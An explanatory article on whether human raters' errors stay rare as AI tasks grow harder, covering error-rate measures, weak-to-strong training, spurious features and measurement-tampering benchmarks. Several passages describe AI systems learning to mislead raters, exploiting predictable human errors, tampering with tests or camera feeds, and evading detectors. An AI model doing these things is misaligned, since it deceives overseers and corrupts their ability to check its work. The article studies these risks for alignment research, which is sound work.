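# Whether human judgment errors remain rare as tasks exceed human competence

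## What is a human judgment error, and rare compared with what?

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A person reads an answer, a summary or a program and approves or rejects it, or picks the better of two. A human judgment error occurs when the verdict disagrees with the facts, as when the person approves a wrong output or rejects a correct one. Much of AI training and checking rests on the assumption that these errors are rare.

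For many everyday tasks, it is reasonable to assume that human judgment errors are rare. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training on human ratings is very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They doubt it will keep working once models produce outputs raters cannot understand.

Human judgments enter training by two main routes. Developers can train a model to imitate answers that people wrote or approved. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and the main model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually start with imitation and fit the reward model afterwards, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.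 *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are easily confused. Correctness is what the developer wants. The human reward is the verdict of a rater, usually one short of time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the rater's verdict, and it shares the rater's weaknesses because developers derive it from such verdicts.

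Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement", and that mistakes people make under time pressure end up in the trained system.

A task exceeds a judge's competence when the judge, with the time and tools available, cannot reliably tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could confidently tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. A short time limit can also put a task beyond a judge's competence. Wen and colleagues gave experienced readers three minutes to check an answer about a passage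 of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Other readers, working without a time limit, had done this task well enough to set the answer key.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish vagueness from difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. People can easily judge whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the question is hard to define precisely. What a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system is hard both to define and to judge. They call such tasks hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is "systematically flawed", and conclude that approval on these tasks does not indicate correctness. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence.

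Calling a verdict an error requires a standard other than the judge's own opinion. For programs, Wen and colleagues used about 34 tests per problem. Nobody has such a standard available for the hardest tasks, but the outputs are still right or wrong. An output is good if it is correct and bad if it is wrong, whatever the judge thinks of it.

### The four possible verdicts

As an easy case, suppose a judge reviews 100 outputs on a task well within their competence. Ninety are good and ten are bad. The judge approves 81 of the good outputs and 2 of the bad ones.

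| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Bad outputs | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The judge wrongly rejects 9 outputs and wrongly approves 2, so the overall error rate, the fraction of all judgments that are wrong, is 11%. A bad output that the judge approves is a misleading output. How serious the 2 misleading outputs seem depends on the group they are compared with. They are 20% of the 10 bad outputs, which is the false positive rate (FPR), and 2.4% of the 83 approved outputs, which is the misleading share. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of good outputs that the judge approves, 81 of 90, or 90%.

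Youden's index, J, is the TPR minus the FPR. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It measures how much more likely the judge is to approve a good output than a bad one. In the easy case, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge who approves everything or tosses a coin has a J of 0, and a judge who approves bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones has a negative J.

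*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with unreliable graders, contains an identity that makes J more concrete. If a fraction p of the outputs is bad and each approval earns one point, the average reward is TPR − J × p. For the easy case, it is 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.83, which matches the 83 approvals. If the model stopped producing bad outputs, the share of good outputs would rise by ten percentage points, but approval would rise by only seven, to 90%.

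Even a yes-or-no verdict can depend on a cut-off chosen by the researchers. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators to rate their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an undecided evaluator counted as rejecting the output. A lower cut-off would have raised both the TPR and the FPR.

### Three senses of "rare"

"Human errors are rare" may mean that few judgments are wrong, that few bad outputs pass, or that few approved outputs are bad. The easy case arguably fits all three, though one in five bad outputs passes, which is "few" only in a loose sense. Each sense has its own majority-error regime, in which errors are more than half of all judgments, of bad outputs, or of approved outputs. A judge can be far into one of these regimes without being near the other two.

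*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* describes a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. The test is wrong for roughly 90 women in 1,000, but of the 98 or so who test positive, 89 are healthy. If a positive result corresponds to approval, and cancer to the quality that approval should indicate, then the test has a low overall error rate, a low FPR and a misleading share of 91%.

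Two hypothetical judges illustrate the remaining cases. A lenient judge sees 95 good outputs and 5 bad ones, and rejects only one, which is bad. A severe judge sees 90 good outputs and 10 bad ones, and approves 30 of the good ones and 1 of the bad ones.

| Case | Good, approved | Bad, approved | Overall error rate | FPR | Misleading share | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 11% | 20% | 2.4% | 0.70 |
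| Mammogram | 9 of 10 | 89 of 990 | 9% | 9% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Lenient judge | 95 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 4% | 80% | 4% | 0.20 |
| Severe judge | 30 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 61% | 10% | 3.2% | 0.23 |

The lenient judge has the lowest overall error rate of the four, so it would rank first on accuracy alone, but it is close to useless as a safeguard. The severe judge gets most outputs wrong, but nearly every output it passes is sound, and its J is still positive. The mammogram has the highest J in the table and also by far the highest misleading share, because it screens so many healthy women and wrongly flags some of them.

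The relevant sense depends on how developers use the verdicts. If they train a model to imitate only the approved outputs, the misleading share is the fraction of bad examples in the training set. If they train a model to predict every verdict, including rejections, the overall error rate is the fraction of wrong labels. If a reviewer's job is to stop dangerous actions, the FPR matters most.

People, including trained professionals, confuse these rates. According to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, medical students and practitioners often confuse the chance that a positive result is right with the chance that the test detects a sick patient, and they neglect how common the disease is. A developer overseeing AI could make the same mistake by finding that raters make few errors on ordinary outputs and inferring that most of the work they approve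 on hard tasks is sound. Harder tasks bring more bad outputs, so a larger share of the approved work will be bad even if raters are no more likely to approve a bad output or reject a good one.

An error rate also depends on which questions are counted. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers this problem for debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The post formally states the assumption that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, then discusses what μ should be. It could be the mix of questions that people normally receive, or the mix that reaches the judge once the debaters have learned to play well, and the two can be very different. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions. If training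 leads the debaters to questions in that 1%, the judge could be wrong on almost every question in the debates, even though the error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar when AI systems do research for human approval, with the remaining mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with identical tables can still differ in whether their errors are random or systematic, which matters for training. A rater who presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the output, makes random errors. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of input, so a model can learn to predict it. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found a likely source of systematic errors. Their evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests and did not try complex inputs such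 as large integers. A program that fails only on large integers would pass that check every time.

Adding raters reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If three raters each err on 10% of outputs, independently of one another, a majority vote errs on 2.8%. If all three have the same blind spot covering 10% of outputs, the vote errs on 10%, and adding more raters with that blind spot doesn't change this. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues similarly that in debate, asking the human often enough can overcome noise, but a protocol can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions.

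Much human error may be systematic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors even in procedures designed to let people check systems more capable than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and infers that the best predictive model of human ratings includes those errors. A system that maximised such ratings would then seek out the cases that people get wrong. Yudkowsky argues from general considerations and does not measure how regular human errors are, so the size of the problem remains an empirical question.

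### Weak-to-strong training

One way to study the consequences is to put a weaker model in the human's place. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the student) learns from a less capable supervisor's labels. These are pseudolabels, which training treats as true even though the supervisor is fallible. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor. On language tasks, the student typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, students usually closed about a tenth of the gap.

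The student therefore does more than copy, but what it learns depends on which errors the supervisor makes as well as how many. This complicates the common hope that rare errors will be a few exceptions in data that otherwise point to the truth. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple linear classifiers on a set of science questions. They first gave the supervisor a subset of the student's input features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the accuracy matched that of the earlier supervisors. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In further tests on language tasks, they placed the same number of errors on the longest prompts, on the shortest, or on the questions that a well-trained strong model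 answered correctly with most confidence, and the results varied widely.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for linear learners that minimise squared error. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one situation and 6 in the other, which is worse than the supervisors' average. The student filters out the part of the supervisors' error that it cannot represent and inherits the rest. The proof does not extend to the nonlinear fine-tuning that developers use on language models.

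## Why might a strong model learn the truth despite rare errors?

When a strong model trains on the verdicts of a fallible judge, at least two rules could explain the labels: an output is approved if it is good (the quality rule), or if the judge would approve it (the approval rule). If the judge rarely errs, the two rules agree on almost every example, and developers hope the model will learn the quality rule. Machine learning researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which a model succeeds on most of its training data for the wrong reason. One standard test case uses photographs of birds.

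### Waterbirds

A spurious feature accompanies the right answer in most training examples but does not make it right. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study such features in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. The birds in the unusual setting are the minority group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

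A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on about 95% of images with this mix, but wrong on every minority image. Such a failure barely lowers average accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues' results with a standard image network show. They scored each combination of bird and background separately and reported the lowest score.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
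|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| One pass, minimising the loss of the worst group | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The last two networks have almost the same average accuracy, but one fails on nearly all the images in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in other data. A network that judged hair colour from celebrity photographs scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. In a language task, sentence pairs containing words such as "never" are often contradictory, so a model can rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences.

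After one pass through the data, the network had apparently learned little besides the background. With further training it also fit the minority images, and its accuracy on new images from the worst group rose to 60%. A rule based on the background cannot fit a waterbird on land, so the network has to use the bird or memorise the picture. Training on the minority labels therefore moves the network towards the truth, and methods that give those labels more weight strengthen this effect.

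### From backgrounds to human approval

When humans judge outputs, looking good to the judge corresponds to the background, and being good corresponds to the bird. The minority group consists of misleading outputs, which are bad but look good, and good outputs that look bad. In the easy case from the previous section, a judge reviewed 100 outputs, wrongly approved 2 and wrongly rejected 9. A model that learned only what this judge approves would be right about 89 of the outputs and wrong about the 11 where appearance and quality disagree.

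The analogy fails because a waterbird over land is correctly labeled "waterbird" in the Waterbirds dataset, while an output that misleads a judge is incorrectly labeled "approved".

| Training example | Label | Does the spurious feature predict the label? | Does the intended feature predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Waterbird | Yes | Yes |
| Waterbird on land | Waterbird | No | Yes |
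| Good output that looks good | Approved | Yes | Yes |
| Bad output that looks good | Approved | Yes | No |

Minority images in Waterbirds are evidence against the spurious feature, whereas misleading outputs are evidence for the approval rule. That rule fits every label by construction, including the wrong ones, so nothing in the training data can count against it. If the model learns the quality rule anyway, the reason must be what it learned earlier and which patterns it picks up most easily.

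Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) observe in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that where the proxy and the truth differ, the developer has only the proxy. One standard remedy for spurious correlation is to show the model more minority examples, but this requires correct labels for those examples. Giving extra weight to outputs that misled the judge, without correcting the labels, would train the model harder on the judge's mistakes. Longer training could have the same effect, though it helped in Waterbirds.

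Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as an especially difficult debiasing problem. Most debiasing research deals with known biases, such as a model's worse performance on a particular minority group. A weak supervisor's bias comes from its lack of ability, and nobody knows which cases it gets wrong. Some methods look for unknown biases automatically, for example by retraining on the examples with the highest loss. With a fallible judge, however, a high loss may mean that the model is right and the label is wrong.

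The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. Waterbirds also has some false labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. Human verdicts can still provide evidence against crude shortcuts. Suppose a judge tends to favour long answers but rejects some that are wrong. Those rejections are evidence against the rule "long answers are good", but not against the rule "approve what this judge approves", which accounts for both the judge's preference for length and the exceptions to it.

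### How much rarity helps

The following illustration is the author's own, not a published result, and gives a rough idea of how much it matters that errors are rare. It uses the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the rule and its exceptions.

Suppose a judge labels n outputs with an overall error rate of e. A learner that adopts the quality rule has to record which labels the rule fails to predict. If it sees no pattern in them, this costs about n × H(e) bits, where

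H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

A learner that adopts the approval rule has no exceptions to record, but it needs K extra bits to describe how the judge makes mistakes. The quality rule gives the shorter explanation as long as n × H(e), the number of bits needed to record its exceptions, is smaller than K.

| Overall error rate | Cost of exceptions, 10,000 labels | Cost of exceptions, 100,000 labels | Labels at which the cost reaches 5,000 bits |
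|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 808 bits | 8,079 bits | about 62,000 |
| 10% | 4,690 bits | 46,900 bits | about 10,700 |
| 30% | 8,813 bits | 88,129 bits | about 5,700 |

Suppose the approval rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the quality rule (K = 5,000), roughly the size of 600 characters of plain text. With 10,000 labels, the quality rule is easily the shorter explanation at an error rate of 1% and clearly the longer one at 30%. Rare errors therefore favour the truth, but the advantage shrinks as data accumulates, because the number of bits needed to record the exceptions grows with the number of labels while K stays the same. At a 1% error rate, the approval rule becomes the shorter explanation after about 62,000 labels.

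K is large when the judge's mistakes are hard to describe. If a rater presses the wrong button at random, no short rule can predict the mistakes. The approval rule then has to list them one by one, just as the quality rule does, so it has no advantage. This fits the earlier finding that students improved on labels with random errors but hardly at all on labels whose errors they could reproduce. A short rule can sometimes describe systematic errors. For example, Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who tried only a few simple tests on each program, came close to following the rule "approve programs that work on small inputs".

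A model can also learn a judge's mistakes one at a time. Suppose the judge's only weakness is a blind spot that causes errors on 1% of labels and takes 200 bits to describe. After about 2,500 labels, describing the blind spot takes fewer bits than listing the errors individually. If a judge has many weaknesses, a model would probably learn the common and simple ones first and the rare or complicated ones much later, if ever.

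The calculation assumes that the simplest way to imitate the judge is to learn the truth and then add the judge's mistakes. This may be wrong for a model that has read a great deal of human writing. Such a model may already represent what people would say about a hard question, but represent the correct answer poorly. K would then be negative, and the approval rule would be the shorter explanation even if the training labels had no errors. Neural networks also do not literally search for the shortest description, so the figures indicate the direction of the effect and should not be read as thresholds. Experiments are needed to measure K for a real model and to determine whether it is even positive.

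### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on the question at OpenAI and first published them in December 2023. Their strongest student was GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, but later studies still build on their design. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and used it to label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those pseudolabels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

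(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly also scores 60%, so it recovers none of the gap.

The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
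|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Improves |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | Worsens |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear gain |

Of the three tasks, the preference task most resembles how developers use human approval, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent which response people prefer. Further training on the conversations without ratings raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

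Their most successful method added an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student only for matching the pseudolabels. The confidence loss also rewards it for committing to its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For the largest students, these predictions eventually made up three quarters of the training target. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

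The method helped little when supervisor and student were close in size, and it made performance worse on some datasets. To set the cut-off for the student's predictions, Burns and colleagues relied on about half the answers in each dataset being correct. A developer who does not know how much of a model's work is bad cannot set the cut-off so easily. The effect still suggests that GPT-4 often had a better answer available than the one in the label, and that plain fine-tuning trained it not to give that answer.

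Burns and colleagues tested directly for imitation. They note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the supervisor's labels should copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When students were much larger than their supervisors, they began to overfit to the supervisors' errors before they had seen the whole dataset once. Their accuracy against the correct answers rose and then fell. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the gap recovered on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the network that stopped early had the worst blind spot.

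Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some of the errors. They did not necessarily copy these errors, since two models may fail on the same hard question even if both train on correct labels. Burns and colleagues were surprised that larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though the larger students had more capacity to fit them. The researchers infer that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least when data is limited.

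To see what happens when imitation is easy, the researchers added to every prompt a sentence disclosing the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could now reproduce every pseudolabel by reading the prompt. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The labels had the same error rate as before and differed only in being easier to predict, so this drop is roughly what one would expect from the calculation with K.

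Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This improved students when the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, but the benefit disappeared once the supervisor's accuracy reached 70% to 80%. They also trained models on correct labels for easy examples only. In chess, this improved average performance but not performance on hard puzzles. Training on correct labels for easy work gives the model no examples of the judge's mistakes to learn from, but the model still has to extend the right rule to work unlike anything in its training set.

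Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiments may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. The knowledge the students recovered may also have appeared in their pretraining data, because people had written about similar questions, and superhuman knowledge could be harder to draw out.

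"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" partly addressed the concern that a strong model may have already seen labelled examples of the task in pretraining. It tested two image models that had been pretrained without any labels. Simple classifiers built on these models were trained on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right on 56.6% of images. They reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, which closed 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and what each could reach when trained on correct labels. A student can therefore surpass its supervisor on a task it never saw labelled in pretraining. The experiment does not show whether a strong model would learn to imitate its supervisor's errors, since these image models had no special ability to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

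Later theory describes the role of imitation more precisely. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) connects a student's gains to the fact that it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making others. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student will overfit to the weak labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, return to Waterbirds among other datasets and show that gains can vanish when the proportion of minority examples differs between the student's data and the supervisor's.

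### Is the truth easier to learn than the judge?

Burns and colleagues are hopeful because a strong model may already have the concepts the supervisor is trying to teach. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the developer wants, and labels with some errors may be enough for that. On this view the truth is salient, meaning prominent among the model's internal representations and easy for training to pick out.

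"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports some measurements that support this. It tested how well a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could recover the correct answers on several language tasks. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to recover from the model's activations. But training the probe required correct labels, which nobody has for tasks beyond human competence.

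Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*. As the previous section described, he holds that raters' errors are regular enough for a good predictive model of human ratings to include them. In terms of the illustration, "compactly describable" errors have a small K, and a system that learns human feedback perfectly has in effect seen an unlimited number of labels. Under those two conditions, the model learns the approval rule at any error rate above zero, so the argument does not require errors to be common. Image classifiers tolerate random label noise, but this is a weak reply because Yudkowsky is concerned with errors that a model can predict.

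A better objection is that the argument describes a limit that training may never reach. Developers start from a pretrained model, use a finite number of labels and stop early, and each of these choices affects which rule the model learns. One reply is that people's most common mistakes are simple, so a model could learn them long before it approached any limit. Burns and colleagues found some support for both sides. Their student models began to learn the supervisor's errors within a single pass through the data, but the larger students learned fewer of them.

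The trend with size is less reassuring because the supervisors were small models rather than people. Human writing contains many human mistakes and much discussion of them, so a larger language model may become better at predicting those mistakes even as it becomes worse at copying a small model. Burns and colleagues propose a future test in which people label questions outside their expertise. That test would bear more directly on the disagreement than another experiment with small models as supervisors.

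*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post by the Redwood Research team behind the 2023 benchmarks, is doubtful about general solutions for a related reason. Methods that reward confidence or consistency assume that the truth is the most salient concept that fits the labels. The post argues that "what humans think" will very likely be more salient than the truth in models pretrained on human text, so such a model could be confident and consistent about human opinion instead. As further evidence against a general solution, it notes that Burns and colleagues found no method that worked reliably across tasks. It proposes looking for problems with special structure that a training method can exploit.

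### Measurement tampering

The structure Redwood has in mind arises in measurement tampering, where an AI system subverts several measurements of an outcome so that they indicate success when the outcome is bad. For example, a coding system might alter the tests that check its program, or another system might replace a camera feed. The post gives two reasons why tampering could be easier to detect than an ordinary mistake. First, failed attempts may leave traces, such as measurements that contradict each other. Second, when all the measurements agree, the reason they agree is different under tampering than under real success. A model that predicts the measurements well may represent that difference internally, even without labels for it.

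Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test the idea. In one, each example is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, which corresponds to a misleading output, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass, perhaps because a rock of equal hardness has replaced it and other code has overwritten the remaining checks. Fake positives made up 10% of the untrusted training examples and real positives 40%, so 20% of the examples that passed all three checks were misleading.

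The developer in this setup has a trusted set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set of harder programs. Some of the untrusted programs involve tampering, but the developer does not know which. One detection method, which uses no correct labels for untrusted programs, trains a probe to distinguish cases with contradictory measurements from trusted cases, then applies it to programs that passed every check. If the probe has learned to detect tampering, it should give fake positives a different score from real ones.

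| Dataset | What a fake positive is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but every check passes | Four methods did much better than simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story deceives its auditors about its profits | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Edits to a text make a false condition appear true | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on correct labels |
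| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines |

In the diamond experiments, Roger and colleagues varied the proportion of fake positives and found that the probe for contradictory measurements stayed accurate across the whole range. A method that exploits the right structure may therefore not need errors to be rare, at least in a simple and artificial setting.

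Of the four datasets, function correctness comes closest to ordinary human judgment. A wrong program that passes its tests resembles the work that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and nobody has interfered with the tests. The dataset also has no failed tampering attempts that leave evidence. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the task's difficulty, since their models predicted neither the test results nor the programs' correctness well. They leave open whether the low scores reflect a realistic problem with the methods or the dataset's differences from real tampering, such as the missing evidence. The post explicitly limits its argument to cases where the measurements would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them. When a task exceeds the judge's competence, however, the judge can be wrong even with honest and complete evidence, and the two structural clues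 may be missing.

Readers of the post also objected that if developers penalise a system whenever they detect tampering, they train it to avoid detection as well as tampering. One commenter added that some tampering differs from desired behaviour only by degree. For example, an assistant that learns from user ratings can become slightly more flattering at each step, with no clear line between pleasing users and manipulating them. Defenders of the approach replied that a detector that uses the model's internal activations might still distinguish the two, because the model would be getting its high rating for a different reason in each case. The benchmarks cannot settle the disagreement, because Roger and colleagues used fixed sets of examples and did not train any system to evade the detectors.

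## How does the share of wrong but approved work change as tasks get harder?

The calculation with K took the judge's error rate as given. In practice, harder tasks raise that rate because the model produces more bad outputs and the judge becomes less able to tell them from good ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, combines the two effects.

Let p be the fraction of outputs that are good. (In the earlier formula for average reward, p was the fraction that are bad.) Good outputs that the judge approves make up p × TPR of all outputs, and misleading outputs make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

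misleading share = (1 − p) × FPR ÷ [(1 − p) × FPR + p × TPR].

More than half of the approved outputs are bad when (1 − p) × FPR exceeds p × TPR. Unless the judge is more likely to approve a bad output than a good one (a negative J), this can happen only if the model is wrong more than half the time. The share of approved outputs that are bad equals the model's failure rate, 1 − p, when J is 0, and is lower when J is positive.

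*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same formula to science, treating a statistical test as a judge of hypotheses. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten of them really have one. The test detects 60% of the real links and wrongly reports a link for 5% of the other variants. It would find about 6 real links and 5,000 false ones, so a reported link has roughly a 0.1% chance of being real. Under the same framework, a well-run clinical trial has about an 85% chance of being right if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand.

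Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that the proof of the claim in the article's title is partly circular, because its model assumes that studies provide little evidence. A similar caution applies to human judges, because whether most approved work is bad depends on the values of p, TPR and FPR put into the formula.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The easy case had 90 good outputs in 100. Two other hypothetical cases follow, a middle one with 50 good outputs in 100 and a hard one with 20.

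| | Easy case | Middle case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs (p) | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| TPR | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| J | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Outputs approved | 83% | 65% | 62% |
| Overall error rate | 11% | 35% | 54% |
| Misleading share | 2.4% | 38% | 77% |

The approval rate falls by three percentage points between the middle and hard cases, while the fraction of good outputs falls by thirty. A developer who saw only the approval rate would notice little difference between the two.

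In the hard case, reviewers misjudge more than half of all outputs and approve more than half of the bad ones, and more than half of the outputs they approve are bad.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the judge

The two causes separate cleanly if one works with odds, here the number of bad outputs for each good one. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable AI components, writes Bayes' rule this way. In this section's terms,

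odds of bad to good among approved outputs = (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR.

The first factor describes the model, and the second describes the judge. Between the easy and hard cases, the model's factor grows 36-fold, from 1/9 to 4, while the judge's factor grows less than fourfold, from 0.22 to 0.86. Together, they raise the odds by a factor of about 139. Swapping the judges between the two cases also shows, in percentages, that the model's factor contributes more to the increase.

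| Misleading share with | Easy-case judge | Hard-case judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% good outputs | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| 20% good outputs | 47% | 77% |

With these numbers, the model's failures account for most of the rise in wrong but approved work. A weaker judge raises that share by 6 percentage points when the model is usually right and by 30 points when it is usually wrong.

The judge's factor also determines how informative an approval is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the accuracy of approved work minus the accuracy of all the work. It is about 8 points in the easy case, 12 in the middle case and 3 in the hard case, where approval raises the chance that an output is good from 20% to 23%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that if a model retries a given task until the judge approves, its accuracy rises with the number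 of attempts allowed, but only up to the accuracy of approved work. In the hard case, even unlimited attempts would yield a good output only 23% of the time. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of AI models as solvers and judges, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from retrying better with ten attempts than with three.

In the hypothetical cases, the judge's TPR falls and FPR rises as tasks get harder. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found only the fall in TPR when 15 language models judged each other's answers. The judges approved fewer correct answers on harder problems, often because they worked out their own solution first and got it wrong. Their FPR showed no clear trend with difficulty and depended much more on which model had made the mistake. In mathematics, one judge approved 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers and 83% of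 a stronger model's. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models reasoned coherently from an early mistake. The size of the effect may differ for human judges. But developers usually give their hardest tasks to their strongest models, so a human judge would face hard problems and strong models' mistakes together.

### When a capable model keeps errors rare

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which can affect the share of wrong but approved work far more than the quality of the judge does. Suppose 98% of a model's outputs are good. If a judge approves everything, only 2% of the approved outputs are bad, and with the hard-case judge, 1.7% are. For most approved outputs to be bad, the judge would have to approve bad outputs at more than 49 times the rate for good ones. So when a model nearly always gets a task right, it is safe to assume that most approved work is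 sound, even if the task is beyond the judge.

However, the approvals carry no information in that situation, because a judge who approves everything would also approve every output of a model that was right only 20% of the time. The developer needs some other reason to believe that p is 98%, and couldn't tell from the approvals if p fell.

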